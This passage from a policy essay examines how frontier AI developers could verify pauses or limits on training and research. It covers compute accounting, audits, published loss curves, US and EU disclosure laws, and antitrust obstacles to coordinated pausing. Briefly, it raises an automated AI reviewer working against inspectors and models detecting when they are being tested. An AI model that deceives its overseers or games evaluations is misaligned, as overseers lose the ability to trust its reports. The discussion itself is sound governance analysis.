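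FlashProve does not prove anything about training. If proving training had the same overhead, a proof of the 35-day run in the earlier example would take the same 20,000 chips almost seven more years. For now, developers who want to prove something about a large training run have to rely on records, repeated training steps and secure hardware.

### Runs that nobody declared

All these methods begin with a run or chip the developer has declared. Anthropic's claim of a delay is harder to check because it concerns something that did not happen. A genuine log can show that a declared run stayed within its limit. The completeness problem is that, to show no other run took place, the developer has to account for everything that could have carried one out.

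Inspectors can solve part of the problem with bookkeeping. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, and inspectors can account for 95% of the chips' time over six weeks. Running at 40% of full speed, the chips could have performed about 7.3 × 10^24 operations in the remaining 5%. That is 30% of the example run, so the inspectors could rule out a secret run of that size but not one a quarter as large. If they accounted for 99% of the time, the unexplained part would shrink to about 6% of the example run. An incomplete account is therefore enough for a rival worried about the next frontier model, as long as the unexplained computing is too little to train one.

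But the account is reliable only if the list of chips is complete. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend checking the whole system in several ways at once. Governments can use satellite images and intelligence to look for sites missing from a declaration, and they can track the sale of chips and of the machines that make them. Inspectors can interview staff. Hardware checks then cover the known sites. Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of finding an undeclared site would together have an 87.5% chance.

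They also estimate which agreements between governments such checks could support.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips, or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
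| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A pact to pause or cap training belongs in the fourth row. The "yes" there is encouraging because Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions: that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve rapidly, and that the rules might have to cover secret military work. But the five years begin only when governments make a serious effort, and a year after the report appeared, employees of the leading AI companies were still petitioning the US government to support such an effort.

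Checking a company is a narrower problem than checking a government, because a rival that wants to check Anthropic needs a list of only the chips that Anthropic owns or rents, not of every chip in the world. Suppliers, cloud providers, landlords and financial auditors all hold parts of that list, and an evaluator could compare them. A company with public shareholders would also find it much harder to keep a data centre secret than a government, which can order its agencies and contractors to do so. An evaluator could therefore probably give American rivals good assurance about one another's large training runs well before one could do the same for the United States and China.

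### Limits on research

A developer that has stopped training can still look for better algorithms and use them after the pause. That is why the AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's six-week delay to gain only days. A pact that aimed to slow AI substantially might therefore have to restrict research as well as training.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could check such restrictions but leaves open which research they would forbid. The main difficulty is that research needs so little hardware. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than the equivalent of eight H100s to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP, which is 1/24,000 of the compute used in the example training run. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster equivalent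 to eight H100s.

Two facts make the task less hopeless. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so frontier researchers eventually need enough chips to attract notice. There are also few such researchers, and Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many people matter for frontier development. Their number may not stay small, because AI is taking over more of the research and a company can copy an AI researcher far more easily than it can hire a human one. But inspectors can monitor an AI's work closely without invading anyone's privacy.

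The paper lists 28 mechanisms and groups them by what they target.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Declared organisations that could do forbidden research | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, record-keeping, signed statements from staff |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what models are asked to do |
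| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Keeping algorithms, data and capable models secure |

Most of these checks have precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. If employees of AI companies could earn a similar reward for reporting violations, their silence would be better evidence that a pause was real.

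Automated code review is the most interesting mechanism on the list for a developer with secrets to protect. An AI would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only what was relevant to compliance, such as that a program contained a new training algorithm. No human inspector would need to see the rest. The obstacles, according to Scher, are that inspectors would have to be sure that the review covered all the code every time, and that the AI was competent and not working against them.

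Other mechanisms reveal less but provide weaker evidence. Five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way. These statements would expose nothing and be easy to introduce, but Scher considers them ineffective against a highly competent cheat. Testing a company's models for unexplained improvement could indicate that forbidden research had occurred, without anyone reading the research. But models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so Scher would treat a surprising score as grounds for further investigation, not as proof.

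Scher considers secret data centres the most serious problem. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best way to find hidden projects, and automated review the best way to monitor declared companies. Reviewing large training runs for new methods would also be especially useful, since the people running a secret project would eventually want to apply their discoveries on large clusters. Whistleblowing, interviews and signed statements would be straightforward to set up, but checks on how chips are used still need much research and development. Scher also warns that a government could misuse several of these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents, and is unsure overall how easy limits on research would be to verify.

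This cautious verdict is more credible because it comes from an institute whose own proposed treaty depends on such limits. A developer that promised to restrict its research could offer a rival some evidence of compliance today, but much weaker evidence than it could offer about a training run.

### OpenAI's loss record

Checks on chips and research concern what goes into a model. A developer can also disclose how quickly its models are improving, as OpenAI did when Pachocki published the company's record of pretraining loss in November 2026. Loss measures how unsure a model is of the next token, so lower is better. It is the logarithm of perplexity, which measures the same thing. A model with a perplexity of 2, or a loss of about 0.69, is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

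A developer that finds a better pretraining algorithm can reach a lower loss with the same compute, so loss reflects progress that a compute cap misses. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz therefore thinks loss is a better basis for pacing than compute, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency.

At METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham used OpenAI's figures to measure its rate of progress. They fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Perplexity improved by roughly 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second. Outsiders could not have worked this out from the company's announcements, but with the figures they needed no access to its models, data or code.

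The cause of the change is less clear. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the most natural explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. It had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and in about March 2026 it produced a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, it may be fairer to average the improvement over the whole period since 2022, which gives between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate instead of seven times. A rival deciding whether OpenAI was speeding up permanently would reach quite different conclusions from the two figures. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of test data.

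Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based partly on perplexity, and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He expects new and transformative capabilities to appear when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. But developers would first need to measure loss in the same unit. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. If two models have the same total loss of 140 on a passage, the one that splits it into 200 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, and the one that splits it into 250 has a loss of 0.56. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, as long as both companies used the same test passages.

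A more serious weakness is that loss measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss figures hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became far more capable through post-training and reasoning. OpenAI could have truthfully shown its rivals those figures without revealing that progress.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining loss. Among reasoning models with public weights, performance at a fixed pretraining loss has improved 52% as fast as the performance of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would be, especially since a cap would push every developer to work harder on post-training.

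Anthropic responded on 4 December, when its chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) and described this as "responding in kind". Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that the limit would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which raises its own alignment problems. Another is that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

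OpenAI disclosed first, without a promise that anyone would follow, and Anthropic, its closest rival, did the same twelve days later. This is a single case, and in the meantime Mowshowitz had publicly urged Anthropic to publish, but it is some evidence against the fear that a developer that discloses first will get nothing in return.

Both curves still depend on the companies' own claims, which technical methods could help check. An evaluator could choose a secret set of test passages and run them through the model on secure hardware that would reveal the score but not the weights. A version of FlashProve might do the same without special hardware. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could prove results on 10 million tokens in about 25 hours, though a larger model would take longer. The completeness problem would remain in a different form, because verifying one model's score would not show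 that the developer has no better model elsewhere.

### How much of the secrecy objection remains

Developers have the strongest case for secrecy when the records that prove their restraint also contain their training methods. These verification techniques can often confirm the restraint without revealing the methods, but how well they work depends on what the developer has promised.

| Restraint | What a trusted evaluator could confirm today | What a rival might confirm in a few years | What remains hard to prove |
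|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap on a training run | Chip logs agree with the declared total | The total is below the cap | That the count includes everything relevant |
| Delay in pretraining | Known clusters ran no large pretraining job | The same, from automatic checks in data centres | That there are no undeclared clusters |
| Waiting period before internal use | Company logs show which model staff used | Proofs that replies came from an older model | That nobody used the new model elsewhere |
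| Limit on loss | The model's score on secret text | The score is within the limit | That no better model exists |
| Limit on research | Code, plans and interviews reveal no forbidden work | Automated review finds none | That nobody ran small experiments |

Secrecy is already a poor excuse for refusing to let others verify a compute cap. An evaluator can compare two independent calculations of the compute used and publish whether the total was below the cap. A developer that refuses even this would need to explain how a competitor could use the answer. Much the same applies to verifying a delay in pretraining, at least between companies in the same country, because the evaluator can look at every known cluster and rivals need to rule out only very large runs.

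The objection is stronger when the checker is a foreign rival that trusts no available evaluator. Hardware that could replace that trust does not yet exist on a large scale, and until it does, a developer can reasonably say that a convincing inspection would expose too much. But that is a reason for developers to help pay for the hardware. Anthropic deserves credit for its work on FlashProve, which it released for anyone to use, including its competitors.

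The objection is strongest against limits on research. Plans, code and conversations are what a company most needs to protect, and an inspector who read all of them might still miss an experiment on eight chips. A limit on loss is easier to check in secret, because an evaluator could report only whether a model's score was within the limit, and a zero-knowledge proof might eventually show this without revealing the score to anyone. Rivals would still learn something about how good the model was, but OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their scores, so neither can easily argue that the next few points on its curve are too sensitive to share.

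A developer can make its restraint more believable to rivals by choosing a form that is easy to check, but the forms that are easiest to check tend to slow AI the least. A six-week pause in pretraining lets research continue, and a cap on compute or loss doesn't restrict reinforcement learning. Rivals who insist on proof may therefore push one another towards promises that are well verified but not very demanding.

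## What the law requires developers to disclose and forbids them to share

As of December 2026, no law requires a developer to tell its rivals whether it has stopped training. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make developers disclose how they manage serious risks, but much of the most useful information goes only to officials, so these laws do little to help a developer prove its restraint to rivals. Antitrust law can also punish competitors for agreeing to stop together, so a developer must be careful about how it approaches them.

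### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so a company can't avoid the law by moving computation from pretraining to post-training (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

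These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. With each new model they must also publish a transparency report with the release date, the intended uses, a summary of the risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. Neither document has to disclose training compute or a training schedule. The report also comes too late to help a rival, because it is due only when the company makes the model available to outsiders. A company could train a model and use it internally for months without publishing anything about it.

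A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A summary might reveal that a company had broken a waiting period, but the office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request.

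Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the unredacted originals for five years. An investigator, but not a competitor, could therefore check a suspicious redaction later.

SB 53 could still make a promise of restraint more credible, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day waiting periods into its framework, breaking one could violate state law. But the company could change the framework, and it would have 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, which is longer than two waiting periods. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is negligible for a company that has just raised $81 billion. Only the state's attorney general can sue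 for the penalty, so a rival that had relied on the framework could not enforce it.

Whistleblower protections may matter more to a rival. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company who can investigate. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so an engineer who told METR that a "paused" cluster was running might have less protection than one who told the attorney general. An engineer whose job was only to run the cluster might not qualify for protection at all.

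New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Legislators revised it in March 2026 to align it with California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the two laws now require the same frameworks and transparency reports. New York will also have a dedicated office, and large developers must file disclosure statements with it every two years. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped a requirement for third-party audits, which would have been the most useful provision for verifying restraint. But the regulator can add publication rules, so it might later require more informative disclosures.

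Neither state's law is entirely secure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### The European Union

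The EU AI Act gives officials a better chance of learning about a training run while it is under way. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example would exceed the European threshold but not California's. On the same 20,000 chips, a run would reach 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^26 FLOP in nearly five months.

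A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate chips to a large run in advance, so they will usually know before the run ends that it will reach the threshold. They must also record training compute and training time, and give the records to the Commission's AI Office on request. The public gets a summary of the training data and a list of models with systemic risk. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

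In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how companies can comply. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, and they must usually have independent evaluators test the model. They publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

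| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| What rivals can read | Risk framework; report on each released model | Much the same as in California | Summary of training data; list of models with systemic risk; some safety summaries |
| What only officials see | Risk summaries about internal use; incident reports | Incident reports; other filings with the new office | Notice of very large training runs; training compute on request |

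The European notices could give rivals some assurance without exposing anyone's plans. If every frontier developer had promised to pause, the Commission could announce that it had received no notice of a new training run that month. That would not rule out a concealed run, or one for a model meant only for internal use, which might fall outside the Act. But a company that broke its promise would have to deceive a regulator as well as its competitors. The Commission does not currently make such announcements.

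### What developers disclose voluntarily

Companies could publish more than these laws require, but most publish little about training. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 the year before to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, xAI scored 14, and the other leading frontier developers were in between. Even a high score would not prove restraint, because the index covers only models already released.

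The White House Accord on Super Intelligence added a voluntary commitment to outside scrutiny. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it calls for four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers.

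The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws, and Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In December, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

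Six companies have promised to admit an outside auditor by the same day, which helps with the problem of who goes first, but they have not committed to the same kind of auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord defines neither who may serve as an auditor nor what independence requires. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or exclude its main risks from the audit. Desai's own firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, also objects that the companies can decide how far their own oversight extends.

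Even a rigorous audit under the accord would establish only whether a company's safety controls work. Rivals still wouldn't know whether the company had slowed or paused training, because a company can have excellent controls while training as fast as it can. A developer that wanted to prove a pause could ask its new auditor to check that too, since the auditor would already be inside the company and the accord does not forbid the extra check.

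### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back products.

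Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that make a pause credible to rivals also make it legally dangerous. To win a case under section 1, a plaintiff must prove that an agreement existed. Parallel behaviour is not enough, because companies often make similar decisions independently. But a credible pause requires the companies to commit themselves, notify one another, verify compliance and punish cheating. A plaintiff could use the documents setting out these arrangements to prove that the companies agreed and what they agreed to do.

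The companies might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but they could still lose. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is beneficial. A developer would be making much the same argument if it claimed that competition in AI was too dangerous.

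Felstead accepts that frontier AI may be different. The engineers' customers could choose whom to hire, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the developers. A court might also be more lenient toward a short pause that began only when a model failed a safety test and that an outsider monitored. The Supreme Court has sometimes declined to apply the per se rule even to limits on output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), it applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league cannot exist without some agreements among its members. That precedent does little to help AI companies, because they can make their products without agreeing to pause.

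A company also has to consider what it would owe if it lost in court. Successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses, and each participant can be liable for the whole amount. If customers proved that a joint pause had cost them $500 million, the companies would owe $1.5 billion. For a company that had to pay the full sum, a 10% chance of losing would mean an expected loss of $150 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 for a false statement about a safety framework is $1 million, so a company's lawyers could reasonably worry more about an honest agreement to pause than about a false statement of that kind.

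Other countries have similar rules. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits, although it exempts some agreements whose benefits consumers share. A pact among American companies that sell in Europe would need to comply with both American and EU law.

### Four forms of coordinated pausing

The legal risk depends on how a pause is organised. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that a developer whose model fails a test stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. The developers would then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume only once they met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares the antitrust risks of the scheme's four versions.

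| Form | What commits the developers | Antitrust risk | Assurance for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure; each decides for itself | Low | Weak |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Uncertain | Stronger |
| Formal agreement | A contract among the developers | High | Strong if verified |
| Legal requirement | A statute | Very low | Strong if the state enforces it |

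Voluntary pausing is legally safest because it involves no agreement, but without one, no developer can count on the others to pause. It is riskier if a developer makes its pause conditional on what its rivals do. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked each to impose restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them because each knew that the others had received the request and that the plan depended on their cooperation. Anthropic has publicly offered to slow down if its rivals do. If they accepted, a plaintiff could argue that the companies had formed an agreement in the same way.

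A company can face antitrust action over an offer that no competitor accepts. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts. Its chief executive had explained on a call with investors how the company would end a price war if its competitor cooperated. The FTC treated this as an unlawful invitation to collude. A call for AI safety is easier to defend than a call for higher prices, especially if it asks for government involvement. Still, following Osgood's advice to explicitly invite the other side to reciprocate is riskier for a company than it was for a superpower.

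Competitors that use a shared auditor avoid a direct contract with each other, but the arrangement still has the effect of one. If Anthropic's model fails a test and the auditor tells OpenAI to stop work on a similar model, Anthropic's result has reduced OpenAI's output. Felstead thinks this is more defensible than a formal agreement, but not clearly lawful. An auditor who only checks whether a company has kept its own announced limit, and has no power to stop anyone else, would create much less legal risk.

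### Exchanging information

Competitors can also break the law by sharing information, even if they don't agree to limit anything. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against manufacturers of cardboard boxes who had given one another their latest prices on request, because the exchange tended to stabilise prices. Courts now usually apply the rule of reason to such exchanges. They are more suspicious when there are few competitors and the information is recent, concerns particular companies and is hidden from customers.

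A rival that wants to confirm a pause needs to know what one company is doing this week, and there are only a few frontier developers. Until 2023, federal antitrust guidance for health care protected some exchanges of information if a third party managed them, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed, with none accounting for more than a quarter of any statistic. People in other industries used the same criteria as a guide. Under a three-month rule, a developer would learn about a six-week pause only after it had ended.

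Compliance information is safer to share than capability information. A statement that a company started no pretraining run in December reveals much less about its products than a training schedule, from which a competitor could estimate release dates. Publishing the statement is also safer than sending it privately to competitors, because customers can use it too. An evaluator can therefore avoid most of the danger of an exchange between rivals by publishing a short verdict and keeping the records confidential.

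Companies' caution has already limited their cooperation. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones, possibly from fear of regulators. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified, according to Just Security, that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect the copying of their models, and had not discussed how to counter it. The members had an obvious commercial interest in working together against copying, though in other cases antitrust law may be an excuse for companies that would rather not cooperate.

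### Attempts to change the law

The Justice Department and the FTC added to the uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. In 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into whether to replace them. Several organisations, including the research institute RAND, urged the agencies to address AI safety. New guidance could explain when the agencies would judge a pause by the rule of reason, but it would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

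There are signs that federal officials would be lenient. Andrew Ferguson, who later became chair of the FTC, voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, and he is now a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines with the companies. But an official's informal approval would not give the companies immunity. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court held that such approval did not excuse an agreement to fix prices.

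Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a proposal in advance, but a review often takes months. A law on joint research ventures limits the damages they face and guarantees that courts will judge them under the rule of reason, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests amending the law to allow temporary restrictions that respond to a specific danger, under a transparent process that others can review.

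On 23 July 2026, a bipartisan group in Congress proposed a more direct solution, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would protect companies that share information about serious AI risks or coordinate delays in developing or releasing models. These risks include a substantial loss of the ability to oversee AI, and AI self-improvement that creates such a danger. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. They would also have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address the risks. The department could still ask a court to stop them.

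A market leader could find it difficult to meet the requirement to act only for safety, because a joint pause also protects its lead. But without some such condition, companies could use safety as a cover for restricting competition. A Just Security article by people who helped develop the proposal and support the bill compares it with the 2015 law that protected companies sharing information about cyberattacks. Congress passed that law 20 months after the agencies had issued guidance. A delay that long would be several times the lead one AI company usually has over the next.

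A statute that required every developer to pause under defined conditions would be a simpler solution. Complying with it would not be a conspiracy, so the companies would not need an exemption. The statute would also provide the public authority that Rawls thought necessary for assurance. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest answer but sees no sign that Congress is about to pass one.

### What legal risk excuses

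A duty to seek mutual restraint does not require a company to break the law or risk ruinous damages. Antitrust risk is therefore a good reason to refuse a formal pact for now, and often to avoid sending records directly to a competitor. But it is a poor reason to avoid outside checks, because a developer can arrange them without its competitors' agreement. It can publish a specific limit, give an outside evaluator access and let the evaluator announce whether the developer has kept to the limit.

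The safest legal course is for each developer to make its restraint verifiable without coordinating with rivals. If Anthropic pauses for its own safety reasons and publishes an evaluator's confirmation, OpenAI may read it, decide by itself that racing has become less attractive, and pause too. Antitrust law generally allows companies to respond independently to public information about their competitors. A developer that will open its records only if its rivals promise to open theirs is asking for an agreement, which carries much more legal risk. Those who think the duty to make restraint verifiable depends on what rivals do are therefore defending the riskier arrangement.

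A developer that independently discloses its restraint gives rivals evidence of what it is doing now, but does not commit itself to continuing. Developers that want lasting mutual restraint need a lawful way to agree on it, which usually requires government help. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has protected competitors from antitrust liability when they jointly and genuinely petition the government, even for laws that would reduce competition. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore campaign together for a compulsory pause that they could not safely arrange by contract.

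A company that cites antitrust law as an obstacle should support new guidance or legislation and admit an evaluator in the meantime. Doing both makes its excuse believable, but if it does neither, rivals can reasonably suspect that it finds the obstacle convenient.

### False claims of restraint

The law rarely requires developers to prove that they have paused, but it can punish them for lying about it. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. Investors in a listed company such as Anthropic can sue if it knowingly misleads them about something important to its share price. A rival might also have a claim for fraud if a developer lied to make it hold back and it lost money because it reasonably believed the lie.

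These laws apply most clearly to specific statements of fact. A company that falsely says it started no pretraining run in December faces much more legal risk than one that says it "expects" to slow down. Rivals can therefore trust a precise, signed statement more than a general promise. If the threat of a lawsuit cut the share of pretenders willing to make the claim from 80% to 40%, a signed statement would reassure a rival as much as the costly act in the earlier example, which was enough to pass the assurance threshold.

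The threat works only if the lie is likely to be discovered. Courts and regulators, unlike competitors, can order a company to produce its records, but they usually need a reason to suspect the company first. An evaluator or a protected whistleblower could supply that reason.
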